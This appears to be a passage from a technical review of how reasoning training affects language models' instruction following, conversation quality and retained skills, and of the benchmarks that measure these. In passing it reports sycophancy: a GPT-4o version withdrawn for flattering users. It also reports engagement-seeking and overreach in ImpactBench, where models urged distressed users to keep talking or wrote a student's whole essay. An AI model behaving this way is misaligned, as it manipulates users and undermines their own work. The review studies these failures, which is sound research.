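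Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, later added terms to its style correction for emoji and for emotional tone, which another language model classified from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When Arena controlled for tone along with the rest of style, expressive models such as Grok 3 fell and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Suppose that training leaves a model's advice intact but flattens its tone, and voters prefer the new version only 40% of the time. After controlling for tone, the regression might put that rate at 50%, which would be a fair estimate of the advice but would hide the decline in conversation.

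Length and tone are mediators, because training changes them and they affect the judge's verdict. Controlling for them leaves only training's other effects on the verdict. This makes sense when the judge's taste would distort the comparison, as when a judge prefers padded answers, but not when researchers want to know whether people still enjoy talking to the model.

Raw votes can mislead too. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and how observers complained about the emoji-heavy version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had entered in Chatbot Arena. Voters may reward charm that they would tire of within a week. However, LMSYS admits that longer answers may be better, in which case correcting for length takes away credit that a model has earned.

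Preferences also vary with the task. Findeis and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena's voters favored concise answers for professional emails and long ones for résumés and cover letters. A single length coefficient averages these preferences, so it would be a poor guide to the right length for a particular task, such as writing a letter of condolence. Arena found that style affected votes differently when models searched the web. It stopped applying style control by default to its ranking of those models in August 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

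Response time raises the same difficulty. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* corrects its ranking for loading time, which seems fair to a slow reasoning model if the ranking is meant to judge its prose. But a 40-second wait for a reply makes the conversation worse for a person in distress. It would be sensible to publish the ranking with and without the correction, along with separate ratings for warmth and clarity.

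### Personality questionnaires

Some researchers use personality questionnaires as a shortcut to measuring how models behave, but two studies from 2026 suggest that the answers are nearly useless as evidence of behavior. A model can appear colder after reasoning training simply because it agrees less strongly that it is considerate.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave 244 models a questionnaire on the Big Five, the standard set of human personality traits. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores, and four of the five traits practically merged into one. Training on instructions also appeared to shift answers toward socially desirable traits.

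The human traits may still have been the wrong ones to measure. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, addressed this by writing 300 items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, with very consistent answers. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them. The average correlation between a model's answers about itself and people's ratings of its behavior was 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for wordiness was higher, at 0.40, but that figure is very uncertain with only 25 models. The correlation for caution, the trait on which the raters were most reliable, was slightly negative.

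LLM judges did much better than the questionnaires, correlating 0.51 on average with people's ratings. But on responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, the questionnaire correlated 0.53 with the judges and only 0.18 with people. A researcher who checked the questionnaire against LLM judges alone would have thought it worked. Correcting for length and formatting didn't remove the effect.

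### Declines that benchmarks miss

A test can also miss a real decline. AlpacaEval's requests are short, and the judge sees one reply to each. Arena-Hard-Auto favors well-defined problems, many of them technical, and excludes multi-turn conversations. A model could become worse at comforting someone over 20 messages without scoring lower on either test.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, is a recent attempt to cover some of what they leave out. It defines 809 behaviors, 460 good for users and 349 bad. For each behavior, a language model writes three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another language model then plays a user with a hidden aim. Certain events must occur at set turns, and between them the simulated user adapts to the replies. A judge model reads the whole conversation and decides whether the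 behavior occurred. Ten models were tested on all six versions for each behavior, for a total of 48,540 conversations.

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports that models showed good behaviors in 68.7% of cases and avoided bad ones in only 53.1%. One model gave balanced advice about a job offer, then said to turn it down when the user pressed for a definite answer. Another began by asking for a student's own ideas but ended up writing the whole essay. Both would have passed a test that scored only the first reply.

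In emotional conversations, the models avoided pet names and endearments only 13.3% of the time, and avoided encouraging the user to keep talking only 1.7% of the time. ImpactBench counts both habits as harmful, but Chatbot Arena voters might well find them warm. A reasoning model that dropped them would look safer on ImpactBench but could look colder on Chatbot Arena.

The judge model's verdict matched the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.667 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable, but the experts covered only 18 of the 809 behaviors, and they often disagreed with one another. Their agreement ranged from 0.121 to 0.538 on the same scale, depending on the behavior, and matching the majority doesn't mean much where the experts barely agreed.

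The Center for Humane Technology objects more broadly that simulated and scripted users are not much like real people. ImpactBench's simulated users are also designed to push models toward failure, so its percentages don't measure how often these failures happen in ordinary use. The benchmark doesn't compare models before and after reasoning training, but someone could do that by running the same scenarios on both versions of one model.

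### A checklist for reported declines

1. Find out what each model started from and whether the researchers tested it before reasoning training.
2. Look for the share of replies that the scoring program couldn't read, and whether the researchers counted them as wrong or left them out.
3. Compare the token limit with the length of the model's reasoning. If the authors don't say how often replies hit the limit, distrust any large drop.
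4. Check that the prompt and sampling settings suit both models, and that thinking was on or off as claimed.
5. Ask for repeated runs and a margin of error, especially when the test has fewer than a few hundred items.
6. Where a language model judged the answers, compare the raw and length-controlled results and see whether people rated a sample.
7. Don't accept a score controlled for tone as evidence about warmth.
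8. Give ratings of actual replies far more weight than questionnaires.
9. Read some of the conversations. An average can hide requests that switched from pass to fail, and a multiple-choice score may not carry over to free answers.

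## Whether training on mathematics erases other skills

Huan and colleagues trained two copies of a base model on the same mathematics problems. The copy trained to imitate solutions became much worse at following instructions, but the copy trained with RL improved slightly on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 69.2 to 70.0. A model can therefore learn a lot of mathematics without getting worse at following instructions. This comparison is the best evidence in their study. The audit of open models that preceded it is weaker evidence than it appears.

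### The audit of open models

Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open models on three groups of four tests each. The first group covered mathematics, and the second covered other reasoning, such as coding and graduate-level science. The third, which they called non-reasoning, comes closest to conversation. It contained IFEval, CoQA (a series of questions about a passage), HaluEval (telling factual statements from made-up ones) and MC-TACO (common sense about time, such as whether a vacation lasts longer than a walk).

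To see whether gains in mathematics carried over, they calculated a Transferability Index (TI) for each model:

relative gain on a test = (score after − score before) / score before

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

If a model improves at mathematics, a positive index means that it also improved on the other tests, and a negative index means that it got worse on them. In the published results for the non-reasoning tests, all nine imitation-trained models had a negative index, from −3.1 to −166.3, while five of the six RL-trained models had a positive one. Huan and colleagues concluded that imitation often causes catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a model learns something new.

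But seven of the nine imitation-trained models began as finished chat models, while all six RL-trained models began as base models, which had less skill to lose. On IFEval, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B scores 80.0 and the base version 47.4. Imitation lowered s1.1-7B's score from 80.0 to 40.2, but it raised the score of DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, which started from a mathematics base, from 32.2 to 46.3. All five reasoning models of this size, four trained by imitation and one by RL, finished between 40 and 49. Their starting scores therefore explain much of the difference in how much they gained or lost.

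The index also magnifies changes in very low scores. The highest value for transfer from mathematics to the non-reasoning tests, +104.5, belongs to an RL-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its CoQA score rose from 0.3 to 1.3 and its HaluEval score from 1.1 to 2.1, gains too small for a user to notice in conversation. Its IFEval and MC-TACO scores both fell slightly.

RL evidently does not always preserve other skills. The IFEval score of one RL-trained model, DAPO-Qwen-32B, fell from 83.8 to 59.8. The real fall may be smaller, because the starting score is oddly higher than the 79.1 of the chat version of the same model.

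### The same mathematics taught in two ways

For the controlled study, Huan and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base using 47,000 mathematics problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote solutions, and they kept those with correct final answers. They trained one copy to imitate solutions that included Qwen3-32B's long chain of thought, and another to imitate solutions it wrote with thinking turned off. They trained the third with RLVR, without a KL penalty.

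| Test | Before training | Imitating reasoning | Imitating plain solutions | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| Non-reasoning average | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

The RL copy kept its other skills despite becoming slightly better at mathematics than the copy that imitated reasoning. On other reasoning tasks, the base model averaged 30.2, the imitation copy 45.3 and the RL copy 51.0 (the paper prints 60.0, but the RL copy's four scores average 51.0).

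The RL copy's index on the non-reasoning tests is +29.3, which is its average relative gain on those tests (51.6%) divided by its average relative gain on the four mathematics tests (175.9%), times 100. The mathematics average is high mainly because scores on two competitions more than quadrupled. The non-reasoning gains are 182% on CoQA, 14% on HaluEval, 9% on MC-TACO and 1% on IFEval. Without CoQA, the average gain is only about 8% and the index drops to +4.6. The IFEval gain is 0.8 points, which could easily be due to chance on a test of about 500 prompts. It is reasonable to conclude that RL preserved these skills, but the evidence that mathematics improved them comes mostly from CoQA, an odd test.

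The index is also misleading for the imitation copies. The copy trained on plain solutions lost less on the non-reasoning tests, yet its index is −250.2, compared with −41.2 for the copy trained on reasoning. Its index is so far below zero because the index divides by the gain in mathematics, which was small for this copy.

A second pair of models, trained on 232,000 questions from mathematics, chemistry, business and other subjects, gave a similar result. The imitation copy scored 31.7 on IFEval, and the RL copy scored 72.0. But RL preserved only some skills, as the RL copy fell from 67.7 to 51.2 on MC-TACO and from 10.0 to 4.8 on CoQA.

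### Lost skills or unreadable answers

On HaluEval, the model chooses between two verdicts, so guessing would be right about half the time. A score of 2.3 is too low to be explained by poor judgment alone, and suggests that the scoring program usually failed to find a verdict. The same pattern appears in Huan and colleagues' own results for Alibaba's finished Qwen3-14B. With the same weights, it scored 70.7 on HaluEval with thinking off and 5.5 with thinking on, and its CoQA score fell from 44.1 to 2.6.

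Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) also provide an outside check in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They trained the same base model on reasoning by the same teacher, but for longer, and it scored 72.8 on HaluEval.

CoQA scores are suspect even without reasoning. The chat version of Qwen2.5-32B scores 9.4, which is implausibly low for a capable model answering questions about a passage it has been given. The scoring program may well expect a short phrase and reject a correct answer written as a full sentence. If so, part of the RL copy's rise from 10.0 to 28.2 could come from answering in a form the program accepts.

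The IFEval result is harder to dismiss, though scoring may explain part of the decline. Qwen3-14B scored 90.5 with thinking off and 42.9 with it on, close to the 42.3 of the copy that imitated reasoning. The scoring program may have treated the chain of thought as part of the reply, in which case a model could break a word limit before it started its answer. At least some of the decline still looks real, because the copy that imitated plain solutions fell to 41.4, and its training examples contained no separate chain of thought. On IFEval and MC-TACO alone, the average was about 68 before training, 40 after imitating reasoning and 72 after RL, so the main contrast doesn't depend on the two doubtful tests.

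In one published example, the prompt asked for an email telling a boss that the writer is quitting, and instructed the model to repeat the request first, with nothing before it. The copy trained with RL repeated the request and wrote a polite resignation. The copy trained to imitate reasoning began by stating what it needed to do, repeated itself for more than 3,000 tokens and never wrote the email.

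### Why a model's own answers disturb it less

Suppose a model answers a certain problem incorrectly 60% of the time, correctly in plain prose 30% of the time, and correctly in clipped notes 10% of the time. RL with a correctness reward only reinforces answers that the model already gives. In the ideal case, it removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in the same proportion, so the model writes plain prose 75% of the time and notes 25% of the time. If the model is instead trained to imitate a teacher that always writes correct answers in notes, it also becomes right every time, but it no longer writes plain prose.

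The KL divergence from the original model is 0.92 under RL and 2.30 under imitation. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that a solution like the RL one is the smallest change that makes every answer correct. They also prove that, under idealized conditions that neural networks don't fully meet, RL ends up at the closest solution the model can represent.

Huan and colleagues measured how far their own models had drifted from the base model. The divergence for the copy that imitated plain solutions was 0.372 on mathematics problems and 0.283 on IFEval prompts, compared with 0.084 and 0.019 for the RL copy. They also checked how highly the base model would have ranked each token that a trained model wrote. The average token had moved by about one place for the RL copy and 10.6 places for the imitation copy. In the resignation email, 14 tokens had shifted in the RL copy's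 version and 158 in the imitation copy's. Many of those 158 were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively".

The 0.283 is the most informative of these figures because the model saw only mathematics during this training, yet how it responded to ordinary instructions changed almost as much as how it did mathematics. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a reason, using a deliberately simple mathematical model of a classifier. Training the classifier to imitate examples also fits it to their style, which can change decisions it used to get right, even if every example is correct.

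Another of Huan and colleagues' measures fits less well. They compressed the models' internal activity into two dimensions and measured how far its center moved. On the non-reasoning tests, it moved almost as far after RL (36.9 units) as after imitation of reasoning (38.2), although the RL model's average score was 53.2 and the imitation model's was 21.1.

The comparison also has two weaknesses as a test of imitation against RL. The copies trained by imitation learned from another model's text, while the copy trained by RL learned from its own, so both the method and the source of the text differed. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was also 50 times higher for imitation.

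### Experiments on finished chat models

Huan and colleagues' controlled study started from a base model, so it can't show how training on mathematics affects a finished chat model. Two other studies from 2025 started from chat models.

Shenfeld and colleagues used RL and imitation to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They tried dozens of training settings and compared the best results from each method. As the new skill improved, scores on six tests of other skills, including IFEval, stayed nearly flat with RL but fell with imitation. The drop was steepest when the model was trained on mathematics by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

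Divergence from the original model predicted this forgetting better than changes in the weights or internal activity did. For the language models, R² was 0.71. The R² of 0.96 mentioned earlier came from a small image classifier. The researchers trained it to tell odd digits from even ones and tested whether it still recognized clothing.

In the digit experiment, the researchers could also calculate which correct labels would change the network least. Training it to imitate those labels caused even less forgetting than RL did. A model that imitated an RL-trained model's answers also forgot no more than the RL-trained model. So imitation need not cause more forgetting than RL if the examples are close to what the model would have written.

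*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring conversation. One of its training tasks was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 41.6% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, the test of open-ended replies. It won 0.0% after being trained to imitate a larger model's puzzle solutions, and 42.0% after RL on the puzzles. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the corresponding figures were 36.5%, 0.4% and 34.6%.

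A fall to zero is too large to be explained by a judge's preference for long answers, and suggests that the model had stopped producing usable replies. Training the Llama model to imitate good answers to instruction-following prompts also lowered its win rate, to 23.5%, so mathematics was not the only cause. RL on the same prompts left it at 43.1%.

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the RL method to see which one protected the model from forgetting. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases. A simpler algorithm, which doesn't compare each answer with the rest of its group, taught the model less but caused similarly little forgetting. They concluded that the protection comes from learning from answers that the model writes as it trains.

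Most surprisingly, a Llama model with one billion parameters lost 25.3 points on other tasks after training on its own correct answers to Countdown, all written before training began. It lost about the same amount (24.2 points) after imitating the larger model. In the Qwen models tested, writing new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most or all of the forgetting. Presumably the old answers stop resembling what the model would now write, so further training on them changes the model more than training on new answers would. A lower learning rate also reduced the forgetting, but then the model didn't learn the new task as well.

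Later work has found the same pattern on other tasks. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) used imitation to train a small model to refute false theorems. The share of true theorems it recognized fell from 27% to zero, because it had learned to produce a counterexample to everything. RL on more false theorems then raised the share to about 66%. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trained models to predict the results of their actions. In a text game about household chores, success fell from 13.0% to 2.8% with imitation and rose to 32.6% with RL on the same data. In simulated customer service, it fell from 31.9% to 27.9% with imitation, a drop close to the margin of error, and rose to 38.8% with RL.

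### How far RL's protection extends

RL was safer for a model's other skills, although KL divergence might have suggested that imitation would be. Imitation penalizes a model for giving low probability to any of the teacher's answers, which encourages it to spread its probability across many answers, while RL lets it settle on a few good ones. Lambert traces the difference to the source of the training answers, which is the teacher in imitation and the model itself in RL.

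Chen and colleagues used bell curves to simulate RL and imitation. When the model had a single hump of probability that had to move to cover a new task, imitation preserved the old skill better, as expected. When it had separate humps for old and new skills, RL moved the new one and left the old one nearly unchanged, while imitation took some probability from the old one. A large language model is probably more like the second case. But as they moved the new task further away, RL also began to erase the old skill.

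*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the KL penalty, which developers normally calculate on prompts from the new task, protects old skills only if the old prompts are similar enough. Algebra problems are very different from a request for a letter of condolence, so a small divergence on algebra may be weak evidence that the model can still write the letter well.

The link between divergence and forgetting is also weaker than *RL's Razor* suggests. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), more divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less forgetting of IFEval on another. Each of these correlations was based on only six runs. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports the link, since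 its models' helpfulness and safety scores fell as divergence grew during training on school mathematics. Larger models lost less, but Shenfeld and colleagues saw no such benefit from size when they compared models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters trained by imitation. Size may therefore help only with some skills or training methods, and neither result is strong evidence about the largest commercial models.

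### Imitation with more training

Ren and colleagues think many failures of imitation training come from stopping too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 worked solutions. After one pass through the data, close to the 1.5 passes Huan and colleagues used, the model's mathematics scores had improved but its IFEval and AlpacaEval scores had fallen. After eight passes, its IFEval score was 68.9, up from 64.2 before training, and a reward model's average score for its AlpacaEval replies had risen from 0.53 to 1.42.

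Early in this training the replies became very long, and performance was usually worst when they were longest. Later they became shorter and better. The model seems to have copied the length of the teacher's replies before it learned how to use that length. That could also explain why the model never wrote the email.

Not every model recovered. A 20-billion-parameter InternLM model still scored lower on IFEval after eight passes than before training (46.9 against 51.1). Weaker models gained little or got worse, and keeping the learning rate high for too long brought the losses back. Training on lower-quality solutions also did harm, and Qwen3-14B-Base scored 52.8 on IFEval after eight passes over one such set.

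Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, object that RL usually gets more data than imitation. In their setup, RL learned from eight answers to each problem and imitation from one. When they gave imitation as many answers as RL, about 138,000 including wrong ones, it did about as well as RL on twelve tests of reasoning outside mathematics. Imitation did better than RL when it learned from a mixture in which 90% of the answers came from the RL-trained model, but that requires running RL first. The tests covered subjects such as science and planning, not conversation.

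Ren and colleagues also trained a model on examples with the chain of thought removed, keeping only the final explanations. It followed instructions slightly better than the model trained on the full reasoning (71.7 against 68.9) and scored higher for its open-ended replies (2.11 against 1.42), but it got only 17.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 66.0%. Both models did better than the base model on all three tests, so training on the long reasoning still improved conversation, though less than training on the explanations alone.

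## Whether reasoning makes models worse at following instructions

One of Ren and colleagues' two models was trained on long reasoning and wrote long reasoning before each answer, while the other did neither. The small gap between their IFEval scores could therefore come from the training or from the reasoning written before each answer. Research on instruction following often doesn't separate these effects, though the difference matters to users because they can often turn off the written reasoning but can't undo a change in the model's weights.

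### Instructions attached to mathematics problems

The best-known evidence against reasoning training comes from MathIF, a test that Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. Each of its 420 prompts combines a mathematics problem, ranging from primary-school to olympiad level, with one, two or three instructions. A program can check all 15 kinds of instruction, which include word limits, required keywords, bans on commas or capital letters, and fixed closing phrases. A prompt might ask for the solution to an algebra problem in fewer than 500 words and without commas.

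Hard accuracy is the share of answers that follow every instruction, while soft accuracy is the share of instructions followed. An answer that follows two of three instructions scores 0 for hard accuracy and 67% for soft accuracy. Hard accuracy can make a model look worse at following instructions than it is, because a model that follows each instruction 60% of the time will follow three independent ones together only 22% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B did best of the 23 models tested, with 50.7% hard accuracy and 67.1% soft accuracy.

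Across the 23 models Fu and colleagues tested, the correlation between hard accuracy and the score on the same problems without instructions is about +0.77. Models that were better at math therefore usually followed instructions better, although the paper says that models that reason more effectively often struggle to obey. Differences in size and developer probably explain much of the correlation, so it can't show that reasoning training is harmless, but it isn't evidence of harm either.

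Fu and colleagues also trained four base models themselves. For distillation they used 18,000 correct solutions by QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, and for RL they rewarded correct answers. These are the results for the two general-purpose models, with hard accuracy as the measure of obedience (all figures are percentages):

| Training | Obedience, 1.5B model | Mathematics, 1.5B model | Obedience, 7B model | Mathematics, 7B model |
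|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 1.2 | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| Distillation | 7.9 | 4.2 | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| Distillation, then RL | 7.9 | 12.5 | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| RL only | 9.5 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 28.4 |
| RL only, with format reward | 11.0 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 24.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter model clearly got worse. It followed all its instructions on 67 of the 420 prompts before training, 33 after distillation and 44 after RL. Distillation lowered the score more than RL did, as in Huan and colleagues' study. The smaller model and the two mathematics specialists succeeded on at most nine fewer prompts after training, which could easily be chance. All four models could barely follow these instructions before training, succeeding on 16% of prompts at most, so their results may not apply to a finished assistant.

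The format reward in the last row gave the model a small bonus for putting its reasoning between special markers. It did not reward following the instructions, yet it brought the larger model back to 61 prompts and raised the smaller one slightly above its starting score. Some of this recovery may come from the scoring, since the markers make it easier for a program to separate the answer from the reasoning. The reward also lowered both models' mathematics scores by about 3.5 points.

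### Length and the supposed trade-off

Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning makes models worse at following instructions by putting more text between the instruction and the answer. In their tests, models followed instructions less often when their reasoning was longer, but harder problems also produce longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain that pattern. In a more direct test, they added the word "Wait" each time a small model tried to stop thinking. Its soft accuracy on easy problems fell steadily as they raised the number of forced continuations from two to eight.

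They also continued RL on DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model with different caps on answer length. Before this training, the model followed the instructions in 72 prompts and averaged 36.1% on a set of mathematics tests. With a cap of 1,000 tokens it followed 80, but its mathematics score fell to 28.7%. With a cap of 4,000 it followed 71 and scored 40.0%, and with a cap of 8,000 it followed 60 and scored 39.8%. Fu and colleagues see a trade-off in these figures, but the 4,000-token run gained almost four points in mathematics while following only one fewer prompt than before training. The 8,000-token run followed 11 fewer prompts than the 4,000-token run, with no further gain in mathematics.

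To make models follow instructions better, Fu and colleagues repeated the instructions at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. Qwen3-32B then followed the instructions in 65 more prompts but solved 26 fewer problems. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, soft accuracy rose by less than a point, while the share of problems solved fell from 51.9% to 30.0%. Fu and colleagues treat the lost accuracy as a consequence of following instructions better. However, any interruption just before the answer might make a model worse at mathematics. Inserting an irrelevant sentence of the same length would show how much of the loss comes from the interruption.

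Fu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than their experiments support. They say their results suggest "an inherent trade-off between the two abilities", and the abstract of their 2026 conference version still describes a "fundamental tension". But none of the training runs rewarded the model for obeying instructions, so the experiments show what can happen when a developer rewards only correct answers and tidy formatting. People who think the loss is avoidable would expect the same result.

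### Asking a model to think first

In *When Thinking Fails* (2025), Li, Yu and colleagues gave models the same requests twice, once with a prompt to reason step by step and once without. The requests came from IFEval and from ComplexBench, which has 1,150 requests whose instructions depend on one another. For example, if a request says to choose a topic and then write a title for it, a model that fails to choose a topic also fails at the title.

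| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, reasoning first | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9 | 79.5 | 66.9 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |

IFEval scores fell by an average of 5.6 points across the 13 models with detailed results, and only Mixtral improved. Li and colleagues later extended the study to more than 20 models and reported consistent drops.

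Most of these models were ordinary chat models prompted to reason, so the biggest losses in the study are weak evidence about models trained to reason. Those models lost much less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6 on IFEval without its thinking mode and 90.2 with it, while DeepSeek's V3 scored 85.2 and its reasoning counterpart, R1, scored 83.3.

The scoring may also exaggerate the decline. In one published example, Claude 3.7 was asked for a haiku in Italian about a yacht, with no commas. It reasoned first and then wrote a haiku without commas, but the response was scored as a failure because the reasoning contained commas. A user would have been happy with that poem. Li and colleagues don't say how many such cases there were.

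Other failures were real. Li and colleagues checked all 541 IFEval requests and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench by hand, and found that reasoning often led a model to focus on the content and miss a simple rule, or to add something helpful that broke one, such as an English explanation in a reply meant to be only in another language. Reasoning helped in other cases. When asked to end a cover letter with an exact phrase, Claude 3.7 added a full stop if it answered directly but not if it reasoned first.

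To explain the failures, Li and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it writes the next one. They averaged the attention that the answer paid to the words of the instructions:

attention drop = average attention without reasoning − average attention with reasoning

Attention to the instruction usually fell with reasoning, and on average it fell more when reasoning had made the answer worse. But attention has to add up to one across all the earlier text, so adding text tends to reduce every token's share. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 20-token instruction in a 100-token prompt would get 20% of it, and after 400 tokens of reasoning only 4%. Some drop is therefore expected even when nothing goes wrong. The larger drop when answers got worse is better evidence, though it comes from models with only 1 to 1.5 billion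 parameters. Li and colleagues also found no meaningful relation between the length of the reasoning and how well models followed instructions, which conflicts with Fu and colleagues' explanation.

Researchers tried four remedies. Showing the model a few corrected examples often made results worse, and lowered Llama-3-8B's IFEval score from 59.0 to 36.8. Letting the model decide whether to reason helped more on ComplexBench than on IFEval. A separate classifier, trained to predict when reasoning would help a particular model, gave the most consistent improvement. It raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's IFEval score from 79.5 to 85.8, but the model scored 86.9 when it never reasoned. Most of the other models also scored lower with the classifier than when they never reasoned.

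In the fourth remedy, the model reviewed its first answer and revised it if necessary. Qwen2.5-7B's score on IFEval rose from 57.7 to 74.3, above the 63.6 it scored without reasoning. So more thinking can improve instruction following if the model uses it to check an answer it has already written. But the review made most models worse on ComplexBench, perhaps because they couldn't reliably judge their own answers to complicated requests.

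### The same weights with thinking on and off

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. It tested five Qwen3 models on IFEval with thinking on and off, using the same weights and requests, and removed the reasoning before scoring the answers. With thinking on, the share of requests on which a model obeyed every instruction fell by 0.55 points for the 14-billion-parameter model, the smallest drop, and by 3.52 points for the smallest model, the largest drop. Of four Hunyuan models from Tencent, three improved by 1.5 to 3.3 points and the fourth didn't change.

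These results also suggest that a scoring fault caused most of the steep fall in Qwen3-14B's IFEval score when Huan and colleagues turned thinking on. In Senthil Kumar's test, the same model scored 76.5 with thinking off and 76.0 with it on.

The small averages conceal a lot of movement. Between 10% and 20% of requests switched between pass and fail in the Qwen3 models. With thinking on, Qwen3-14B passed about 26 requests that it had failed with thinking off, and failed about 29 that it had passed. Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 kinds of instruction by what happened to them:

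| With thinking on | Instructions | Change in Qwen3 (points) | Change in Hunyuan (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Number of words, frequency of a letter, number of highlighted sections, number of placeholders, first word of a given paragraph | +5.3 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
| Worse | All capitals, all lowercase, no commas, quotation marks around the reply, exact ending, repeating the request, two separated answers, postscript, reply in a set language | −8.5 | −5.3 to −9.6 |
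| No stable direction | Forbidden words, required keywords, bullet points, titles and seven others | +0.6 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

Most of the instructions that improved require a model to count or to plan the whole reply. Most of those that got worse must be followed at every character or at one exact spot, so a single mistake violates them. The Qwen3 column is partly circular, because Senthil Kumar grouped the instructions by how Qwen3 did on them. The Hunyuan column is the real test, because the groups were already fixed. All four models followed the same pattern.

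Longer answers account for much of the decline, because they give the model more chances to make a mistake. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 30%, the drop in scores on the exact rules shrank from 8.5 points to 1.6. That comparison leaves out the cases where thinking changed the length most, so it may understate the harm.

A model appears able to discuss an instruction at length and still break it, so simple forgetting doesn't seem to explain the failures. A separate model scored how closely each chain of thought dealt with the instruction. For the counting and planning instructions, this score was almost unrelated to whether the answer followed the instruction (a correlation of 0.02). The reasoning was most relevant in the 39 cases where thinking had turned a success into a failure. There are too few cases to conclude much.

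Some of the harm may start before the model writes any reasoning, because turning thinking on seems to change how the model processes the request. Senthil Kumar recorded the models' internal activity while they processed a request in the mode that succeeded, then copied parts of it into the mode that failed. In 52% of the reversals on exact rules, at least one of these copies fixed the failure, compared with 31% on counting and planning rules.

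According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), turning thinking off in Qwen3 inserts an empty reasoning section, which the model has learned to follow with a direct answer. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that models with thinking turned off often kept reasoning in their visible answers to multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Comparing a model's results with thinking on and off also doesn't show what the reasoning training did.

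### A word limit and a banned word

Suppose the bereaved daughter now wants a short note to her father's colleagues. She asks for fewer than 30 words and bans the word "passed", which her father hated. In this invented example, the model first answers without thinking:

> I am writing to let you know that my father, Alan, died on Sunday after a short illness. He often spoke very fondly of his years working with you all.

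The note avoids the banned word but has 34 words. With thinking on, the model drafts the same note, counts the words and cuts the opening. It then decides that "died" sounds blunt in so short a note, and softens it:

> My father, Alan, passed away on Sunday after a short illness. He often spoke fondly of his years working with you all.

This version has 22 words, which is within the limit, but it contains the banned word. Thinking let the model count the words, but it also let the model revise the tone and break a rule that its first draft had followed. Replacing "passed away" with "died" would satisfy both requests, so a final check against the instructions would have been enough to fix the mistake.

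Both notes score 0 on hard accuracy and 50% on soft accuracy, so a researcher looking only at averages would conclude that thinking had no effect. The daughter would probably much prefer the first note, since five extra words matter less to her than the word her father hated. Thinking doesn't usually have this effect on banned words, and in Qwen3 its effect on them had no consistent direction. But the example shows how a model can improve on one instruction and fail another in the same reply.

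### Instructions about the reasoning itself

In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models obey instructions about how to reason. They combined 300 mathematics, science and common-sense questions with six kinds of instruction: reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a disclaimer, use the JSON data format, write only in capitals, or avoid commas. They then repeated the test with the instructions applied to an explanation in the visible reply instead.

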